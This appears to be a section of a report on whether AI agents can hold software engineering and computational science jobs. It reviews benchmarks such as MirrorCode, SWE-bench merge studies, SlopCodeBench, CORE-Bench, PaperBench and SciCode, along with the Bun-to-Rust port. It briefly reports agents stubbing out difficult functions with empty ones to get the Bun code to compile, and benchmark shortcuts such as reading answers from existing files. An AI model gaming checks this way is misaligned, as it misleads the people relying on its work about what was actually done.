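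SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores agents by the total payment for the jobs they complete. It has more than 1,400 jobs that companies paid freelancers to do through Upwork, priced from $50 to $32,000 and worth $1 million in total. In some jobs the model writes code, and in others it chooses between competing proposals as a manager would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $400,000 in the original tests, but it is far behind current models.

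Among these newer benchmarks, scores are highest on Agents on Rails, which the Ruby on Rails project runs. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 tie at the 92% described earlier. The assignments are short and all involve the same web application, and the project is preparing more realistic work for the next stage. The benchmark also tests agents on the framework's conventions. Each task has a built-in Rails function that an experienced developer would use. Kryukov and Petrov report that Fable 5.1 recalled this function unprompted in only 41% of runs, the best result so far. Code written without the built-in function can pass every test, but it leaves the team with more code to maintain.

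### Rebuilding whole programs

All these tasks are small compared with a project that takes an engineer weeks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR co-developed, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Its 25 programs include tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression.

The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program as often as it likes. It then writes its own version without internet access. To pass, that version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of these are hidden from the agent so that it can't pass by storing the right answers. The original program isn't available during scoring, so the agent's version can't call it.

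Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks, but nobody timed a person doing the work. The rebuilt version failed one of 2,001 tests, so it doesn't count as a pass under the benchmark's rule, though an employer would probably not mind.

Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark came out, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses a different budget, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

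The original programs are open source, so the models' training data probably included some of the code. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it can't explain all the successes.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest example comes from Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the crashes caused by mistakes in doing so. The Rust language prevents many of these mistakes automatically, so in May 2026 he used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

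*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun's code into Rust. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The first complete translation didn't run, and after he resolved some structural problems it still had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six platforms.

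The computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase well would have needed a year. If he is right, that would be about $55,000 per engineer-year, excluding his own time. Nobody tested that estimate, and he is not a neutral source. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

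The new version of Bun is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun. However, the new version was still available only as a test release in mid-July.

Sumner also repeatedly had to notice problems and change the agents' instructions. Early on, the agents overwrote each other's work. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. The port is therefore very good evidence of what an expert can do with agents, but weaker evidence that agents could have done the project without him.

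### Why maintenance is different

In MirrorCode and the Bun port, unlike in most engineering work, a working program already defines the right answer. To find out what gotree should do with a strange input, an agent can run gotree. Bun's tests, which make more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they worked on the new version without translation. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, because the agents could keep trying until each test passed.

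An engineer fixing a bug that makes an invoice one cent too high can't look up the answer. An existing test might even require the wrong total, and then the engineer has to change the test too. Similarly, the tests for a new feature don't exist until someone has decided what the feature should do. An agent that aims only to pass the current tests can't make that decision.

Even Bun's tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has fixed. In one case, the code looked almost the same in both languages, but the original updated a list inside a safety check. Rust removes this type of check from the finished product to save time, so the update disappeared too and a feature for web developers broke. More of these mistakes would probably have gone unnoticed in a codebase with fewer tests.

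MirrorCode also compares only what the programs do, so an agent could write code that no person could understand and still get full marks. This matters little if nobody ever changes the program again, but in maintenance somebody has to. Sumner avoided part of this problem by keeping the new code as close as possible to the old, so that his team would recognize it, and he left further improvements for later.

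Migration is part of an engineer's job, so success at it should count. To test maintenance as well, MirrorCode's designers could continue after the agent has rebuilt a program. They could request a series of features and changes that the original never had, some vague and some in conflict with earlier requests. Each request would go to an agent that starts with only the code and notes left by the previous agent. If the early code was badly organized, the later changes should take longer and break more.

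## Software engineering: would the change be accepted?

One way to correct the one-cent invoice error is to copy the rounding function into the invoice code and change only the copy. The invoice tests would pass and the tax report would keep its old totals. The maintainers, who decide which changes go into the codebase, would probably still reject the fix, because anyone who later changes the rounding rule would have to know about both copies.

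Maintainers also turn down working code for more ordinary reasons. The change may lack documentation or a test that would catch the error if it came back. It may ignore the project's conventions, or reformat hundreds of unrelated lines that somebody has to read. These problems make more work for the team, but SWE-bench's tests don't detect them because they only check how the program behaves.

One task in METR's 2025 study is to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The maintainer's version calls a function that counts the characters and then steps through the text. The agent's version adds three checks on the type of input and a helper function that finds every boundary between characters. The extra code isn't necessarily wrong, but the project would have to maintain it.

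### From passing tests to merging

METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions in full and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

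Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the tasks originally took. The agent had therefore done useful work, but an employer would still have needed an engineer to finish it. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers were not maintainers of these projects.

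A second study addressed both weaknesses. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know who or what had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

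The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

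Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

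The 68% baseline is low for patches that the same projects had already accepted. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree on. The baseline is also uncertain, because with 47 patches its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62% of the human standard. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

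The comparison is also unequal, because the human patches had been through review before the projects first merged them, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The models it tested are also more than a year old, but Claude Opus 5.5's results on Senior SWE-Bench suggest that newer models have a similar gap.

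### What a merge proves

Real merge decisions depend on more than the code, so they are not necessarily better evidence than an experiment. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that attributes of the submitter had the largest influence on whether a project merged them. A project can be more likely to merge a weak change if it trusts the contributor, and less likely to merge a good one if it comes from an unknown agent's account.

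Some merges also involve little or no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. OpenAI's Codex had the fastest merges, possibly because people gave it simpler tasks. A high merge rate could therefore reflect good code, easy tasks or inattentive reviewers.

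### Code quality over successive changes

A reviewer has to guess whether a change will cause trouble later. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether it does by having agents keep working on the same code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to build 36 programs, each from a series of specifications, 196 in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add JavaScript and C++ support, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for three more languages. At each step the agent gets its earlier code but not the earlier conversation. If it built the first version around Python alone, it has to rewrite much of the program at the second step.

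GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the steps, and no agent completed a whole problem. The standard is strict because tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored those older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the steps.

They also measured how the code changed. Their "structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They count the independent paths through each function, which increase with every "if" or loop, and calculate

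mass = paths × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the total mass of functions with more than 10 paths, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. If the agent adds a new feature to the large function and it grows to 21 paths and 144 lines, its mass becomes 252 and erosion rises to 76%. If the agent instead writes a separate function with 5 paths and 25 lines, erosion falls to 60%.

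Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and redundant code in 75.5%. The agents' programs were twice as eroded as 473 human-run Python projects and had 2.3 times as much redundant code. The redundancy comparison is less fair, because Orlanski and colleagues partly defined redundancy with rules for wasteful patterns seen in agents' code. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline afterwards.

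It is less clear that the decline matters. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which runs each task twice, once on code with the developers' own history and once on code that an agent has already modified. The difference between the two results measures how much the agent's earlier changes hinder the next task. When those changes had passed their tests, the study detected no such effect. None of the code properties it examined predicted which code would hinder the next task, which is a reason to be cautious about measures such as erosion.

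Most of the cost in SWE-Maintain came from tests that the agent had caused to fail. Later agents almost never repaired these failures, and the failures built up over a series of tasks. Other benchmarks point to the same weakness. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) gives agents successive stages of a project's development and measures how much of the new functionality they deliver and how many working features they break. *SWE-CI* (2026) starts from an old version of a project and uses a later version's tests as the target. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), one agent then turns the failing tests into written requirements and another changes the code, until all tests pass or they run out of attempts. SWE-CI found that the 20 models it tested struggled particularly to avoid breaking existing behavior.

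SWE-Maintain measures how well later agents work with the code, but a person might find the same code much harder to work with. SlopCodeBench starts its agents with an empty folder, so it doesn't test how they work in a large codebase shaped by other people's decisions. None of these benchmarks shows how an agent's code affects a team of engineers after six months.

### Engineers who work with AI

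Field studies observe real teams. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI.

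Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Employees' own estimates are therefore poor evidence of whether AI helps.

The trial used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

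METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speedup on tasks where developers expected large savings, compared with 6% overall. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but its data can't show by how much.

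He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI accounted for only part of the increase. The study's main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is a 1.46-fold gain per developer.

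Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%.

These rates are hard to interpret because review changed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. If reviewers look less closely, a stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality. Revert rates are better evidence, but they miss faults that engineers fix without undoing the change. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI in which bugs per developer and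 incidents per pull request grew several times faster than productivity. This is a vendor's own data, but it shows why a flat revert rate is not enough to establish that quality held steady.

More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent together increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Four large app marketplaces had more new apps but no increase in total use.

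Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. If code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight (an assumption to keep the example simple), output is

*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

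When the amount of code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) are both 1, output (*Y*) is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The main way past this limit is for AI to do the later stages too, including review and release.

Measuring output by merged code has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some colleagues at METR dispute his conclusions. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but SlopCodeBench gives some reason to doubt that it is as concise.

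All of these field studies measure people working with AI, so they don't show how well an AI system would do the job on its own. By April 2026, He and colleagues' company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but it still employed engineers, who worked with the tools. Their output could rise a lot even if the agent would fail within a week without supervision. The slowdown in METR's trial doesn't prove that an agent is incompetent, because a developer can lose time checking work that was already correct.

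### A convincing demonstration

A company would have to give an agent a software engineering job to show that the agent can hold one. The following specification is this report's own synthesis of the evidence, not an established test.

The agent should work on a private codebase of at least several hundred thousand lines that neither it nor its developers have seen. METR had to throw out several runs in its 2025 study because the agent found the human solution on GitHub. Much of the code should be old. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant.

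Newly hired engineers should do the same job alongside the agent. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, so the agent's acceptance rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. A coordinator should assign requests at random before anyone can choose which ones suit an AI, because such choices spoiled METR's follow-up. The agent and the engineers should receive the requests as colleagues wrote them, and should be able to ask questions and revise their work after review. Some requests should call for an investigation or a refusal instead of new code.

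The maintainers who review the work should not know who wrote it, since the submitter's identity influences merge decisions. They should also have to give written reasons, because an approval without comments doesn't show that anyone read the code. Anonymity will be difficult to maintain for months. The coordinator could use neutral account names for code and chat, and delay changes that arrive implausibly fast. The staff should know from the start that some of these accounts belong to an AI. If reviewers record a guess about each author, the company can check whether their guesses affected their decisions.

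The trial should last at least three months, with the agent building on its own earlier changes, because broken features accumulate. A trial of that length would also produce enough work to compare. Three engineers who each submit 21 pull requests a month, the rate at He and colleagues' company before it set its target, would submit about 190 in three months. With 200 changes on each side and acceptance rates near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. The company should decide beforehand how far the agent's acceptance rate can fall below the engineers' before the agent fails.

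Every minute that people spend on the agent's work should count against it, including time spent writing instructions, restarting the agent and repairing its code. Otherwise, the trial would measure a person working with AI, as the field studies do. Reviewers' time matters most, because the agent's changes could be accepted as often as the engineers' and still take twice as long to review.

After the trial, the company should keep counting reverts, faults and incidents for several months and trace each one to the change that caused it. It should also compare how long engineers take to modify the agent's code and their new colleagues' code, which would help show whether erosion matters to people. Serious faults will be too rare for one company to compare precisely. If 2% of changes cause one, 200 changes would produce about four, and an agent with twice that rate would produce about eight,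 a difference that could easily arise by chance. Several companies would have to run the same trial before anyone could say that the agent's work is as safe to keep as an engineer's.

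## Computational science: from rerunning a study to original research

A remote computational scientist works only with data, code, published papers and messages to colleagues. The job includes building simulations, analyzing measurements that other people collected, checking published findings and deciding which questions are worth the effort. Mistakes may go unnoticed for years because a wrong result can look just like a right one, whereas an engineer's faulty change usually makes the software malfunction sooner or later.

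Suppose a river authority sends a scientist twelve years of water temperatures and asks whether a dam that opened in the sixth year has warmed the river. The average has risen by one degree since then. But somebody moved a sensor from a shaded bank to a sunny one in the same year, and the later summers were hot everywhere. The scientist looks for studies of similar dams, asks the authority where the sensor used to be, and tries to separate the dam's effect from the weather. The scientist may find that these data can't settle the question. The calculation might take only an afternoon, but most of the skill lies in deciding which calculation would answer the question.

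Tests of AI systems on scientific work differ mainly in how much of this somebody has already decided.

| Kind of work | In the river example | What a grader can check against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction | Rerun another team's code on its data | The published numbers |
| Replication | Rebuild another team's analysis from its paper | The published numbers and methods |
| Scientific programming | Write a program for a given model of heat flow | Test values or a measurable score |
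| Open-ended research | Find out whether the dam warmed the river | No agreed answer |

### Rerunning a study

Researchers at Princeton University released CORE-Bench in 2024 to test whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's computational results. In its hardest version, the agent receives the paper's code, data and README file, but no script or software environment for running the code. It has to install what the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the output and figures. A program compares the answers with the known results.

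The best agent in the original study solved 21% of these tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a later comparison of many agents, lists GPT-4.1 at 33.3% and GPT-5 at 26.7%, both in the scaffold supplied with the benchmark. Newer agents then came close to a perfect score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues read these agents' logs to find out how. They found errors in 15 tasks, and 20 tasks where an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file that was already there. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these flaws.

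The corrected version has 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them, and several other agents missed only one. Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, mostly outside the fields in the original benchmark. Two agents solved all 19. With so few tasks, however, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

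The scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 had a perfect score. The agents were also bad at estimating their own success. In repeated runs, five OpenAI models passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence depended on how many errors they had met along the way, and that number was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. An employer therefore couldn't use the reported confidence to decide which results to check.

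In a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people reproduced studies about twice as fast with an AI agent's help. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the person finished.

Agents can now do this part of the job well, at least for papers like those in the benchmark. CORE-Bench only includes papers whose code is known to run, whereas a working scientist often has to find out whether a failure is their own fault or the original team's. Reproduction also can't detect the original team's mistakes. If another team had analyzed the river and overlooked the moved sensor, rerunning its code would reproduce the same false warming.

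### Rebuilding a study from its paper

A replication starts from the written description. In PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, the agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers, with some clarifications from its authors. It has to write the code for the experiments without looking at the authors' version. It submits this code with a script that runs everything, and the testers run the script on a fresh machine.

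Each paper's grading rubric is a tree. The root is the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the leaves are requirements small enough to mark as met or not met. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. Each leaf concerns whether the code is right, whether it runs, or whether the results match the paper. An automated judge marks the leaves, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it.

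Suppose a paper's requirements are split into a method branch with a weight of 2 and a results branch with a weight of 1. An agent that meets three of four equally weighted method requirements and none of the results requirements scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 50%. This is a fair measure of how much work the agent completed, but the agent has not replicated any of the paper's findings, so a client still couldn't tell whether the paper was right.

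PaperBench also has a human baseline. People with a PhD in machine learning, or studying for one, worked for 48 hours on three of the papers and scored 41.4%, counting the best of three attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. It was ahead until the humans overtook it after about a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% over all 20 papers.

Both models are long out of date, but the human score is still useful because it shows how far below 100% a specialist can score after two days of work. Counting the best of three attempts overstates how well one typical specialist would do. The clarifications make the task easier than replication usually is, since papers often leave out details that a scientist then has to guess or ask the authors about.

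ReplicationBench (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to astrophysics. The agent receives a published paper and must reproduce its key results, including the derivations and data analysis. The original authors helped choose the tasks, and the scoring covers whether the answer is correct and whether the agent followed the paper's method. The best models in 2025 scored below 20%. Astrophysics suits this test because much of its data is public and the analysis happens entirely on a computer.

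### Writing scientific programs

SciCode (2024) gives a model a research problem that the designers have split into steps. One problem might require a formula for the forces between particles, then a program for their motion, then a simulation. The model writes a Python function for each step, and tests compare each function's output with reference values. The model solves the whole problem only if every step passes.

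Scores stopped rising in 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as the model it replaced. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems by working through the science again. They found that the benchmark largely caused the plateau, which had looked like a limit in the models' scientific ability.

They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct answers. These affected 58 of the 64 problems that they could repair. In one problem, the model has to split a matrix into two factors by a standard method. The method's last step can flip the sign of one column or leave it alone. Both versions are valid, but the tests accepted only one and the instructions didn't say which. A reviewer would have needed specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to notice 78% of the harmful defects.

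After the corrections, the same 12 models did much better:

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |

Scores for whole problems changed most because a single bad test makes a problem impossible to pass. Problems average about 4.5 steps, so a model that passes 98.3% of steps should complete about 93% of problems (0.983^4.5) if its failures are independent. This is close to what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved.

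A correction can also make a benchmark too easy, for instance if the new instructions give away part of the solution. Hu and colleagues had a second specialist check every change, and they tightened eight tests that had been too lenient. For four models, they traced all 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction, which is good evidence that the old scores were too low.

Those scores come from runs in which the model also received background notes written by an expert. Without the notes, GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of the problems instead of 90.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 57.8% instead of 78.1%. A working scientist has to find this background without help, so the lower scores better reflect the job.

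Some of the mistakes in these runs would be dangerous in practice. One problem specifies an unusual form of a method for solving equations, and all three models that Hu and colleagues examined replaced it with the textbook form. The resulting program can run without errors and produce believable numbers. The equivalent mistake in the river example would be using a standard open-water model for a stream that flows mostly under trees.

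ScienceAgentBench (2024) is less specialized, with 102 tasks from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographic information science, and psychology and neuroscience. The agent receives an instruction and a dataset, and must return a single program that runs and produces a result meeting the task's criteria. The best of the original agents solved 32.4% of the tasks in up to three attempts each, and the reasoning model o1-preview reached 42.2%. The problems with SciCode are a reason not to treat low scores like these as evidence of the models' limits until specialists have checked the tests.

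Another approach gives the system a score to improve instead of a known answer to reproduce. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google described such a system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025). It receives a dataset, a starting program and a measure of quality, such as the error in a forecast. A language model rewrites the program, the system runs and scores each new version, and a search procedure decides which version to develop next. The system can test far more ideas than a person would have the patience to try.

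The system found 40 new methods for combining data on individual cells that outperformed the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast hospital admissions for COVID-19 more accurately than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These are real scientific contributions because they were not in any answer key.

However, a person had already chosen the measure, which is often the difficult decision. A program could predict the river's temperature very accurately from the date and the air temperature alone, without providing any information about the dam. Long searches can also find programs that fit the scoring data by chance, so the winning program needs a final test on data not used in the search.

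### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, and its authors graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. In this "shadow evaluation", as Kirgis and colleagues call it, the agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

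They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to work around a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

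The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on each one as soon as a test failed. In the persona project, the agent stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. In the data project, the agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

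AI reviewers of the drafts raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate. The reviews therefore don't show that AI can already recognize good research and only has trouble producing it.

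Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the earlier failure. This agent made better use of real data but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on early ideas, which left little for testing its best one properly.

Two questions are too few for a general conclusion, because an agent that succeeded on half of such questions would fail on both a quarter of the time. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These papers were probably bad enough that a blind reviewer would have rejected them too, but a closer case would need blind reviewers. The study also has no comparison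 with a newly hired researcher given the same question and the same six days.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. The best evidence about a newer one comes from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document that thezvi quotes. In an exercise about biological risks, teams had 16 hours to write a research report with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5.

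The experts who assessed the reports found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. No report from any of these exercises has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. People worked with the model, so the exercise doesn't show what it would have done alone. Still, the faults resemble those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where the AI also did a large amount of competent work but was poor at judging which parts of it mattered.

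Anthropic reports a much more favorable result in the same system card: Mythos 5.2 solves "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR, which tested the model before its release, called it a substantial improvement on tasks with verifiable answers. A model could do very well on those tasks and still write a poor paper about the river, because the paper's research question has no verified answer.

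### Checking, credit and selection

AI developers increasingly announce discoveries, and an actual discovery would be better evidence than any benchmark. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In 1983, physicists showed that black holes form abruptly when certain large imaginary universes heat up. Others began the same calculation for very small universes in 2003, but the work was too laborious to finish. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 completed it largely on its own and found that the change is abrupt there too.

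Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. The company planned to publish the results in the following months. Until other scientists can examine the model and the data used for the comparison, the claim rests only on the developer's account.

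Even full publication may not be enough if there is too much to read. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each one properly, the whole set would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This removes most of the work of looking for gaps in an argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and interesting. OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Most computational science has nothing like Lean, since its results can depend on facts that a proof checker can't confirm, such as whether somebody moved a temperature sensor.

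It can also be hard to tell who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen replied that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A scientist who receives a colleague's unpublished results is expected to say so. The equivalent for an AI is a complete record of what people gave it, including files, hints and corrections. Without it, nobody can separate the AI's contribution from what people told it.

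Announcements also leave out failures. Solving two physics problems is stronger evidence of a model's ability if it attempted three than if it attempted 3,000. Peer review doesn't solve this, because reviewers see only the papers that a developer chooses to submit. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues describe a more transparent case, in which the company Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop and disclosed that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

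A collection of successes shows that the system can sometimes do the work, which may be reason enough for a mathematician with a hard problem to use it. But an employer filling a job needs to know how often it succeeds and how much it costs to tell the successes from the failures.

### How much research AI does at the laboratories

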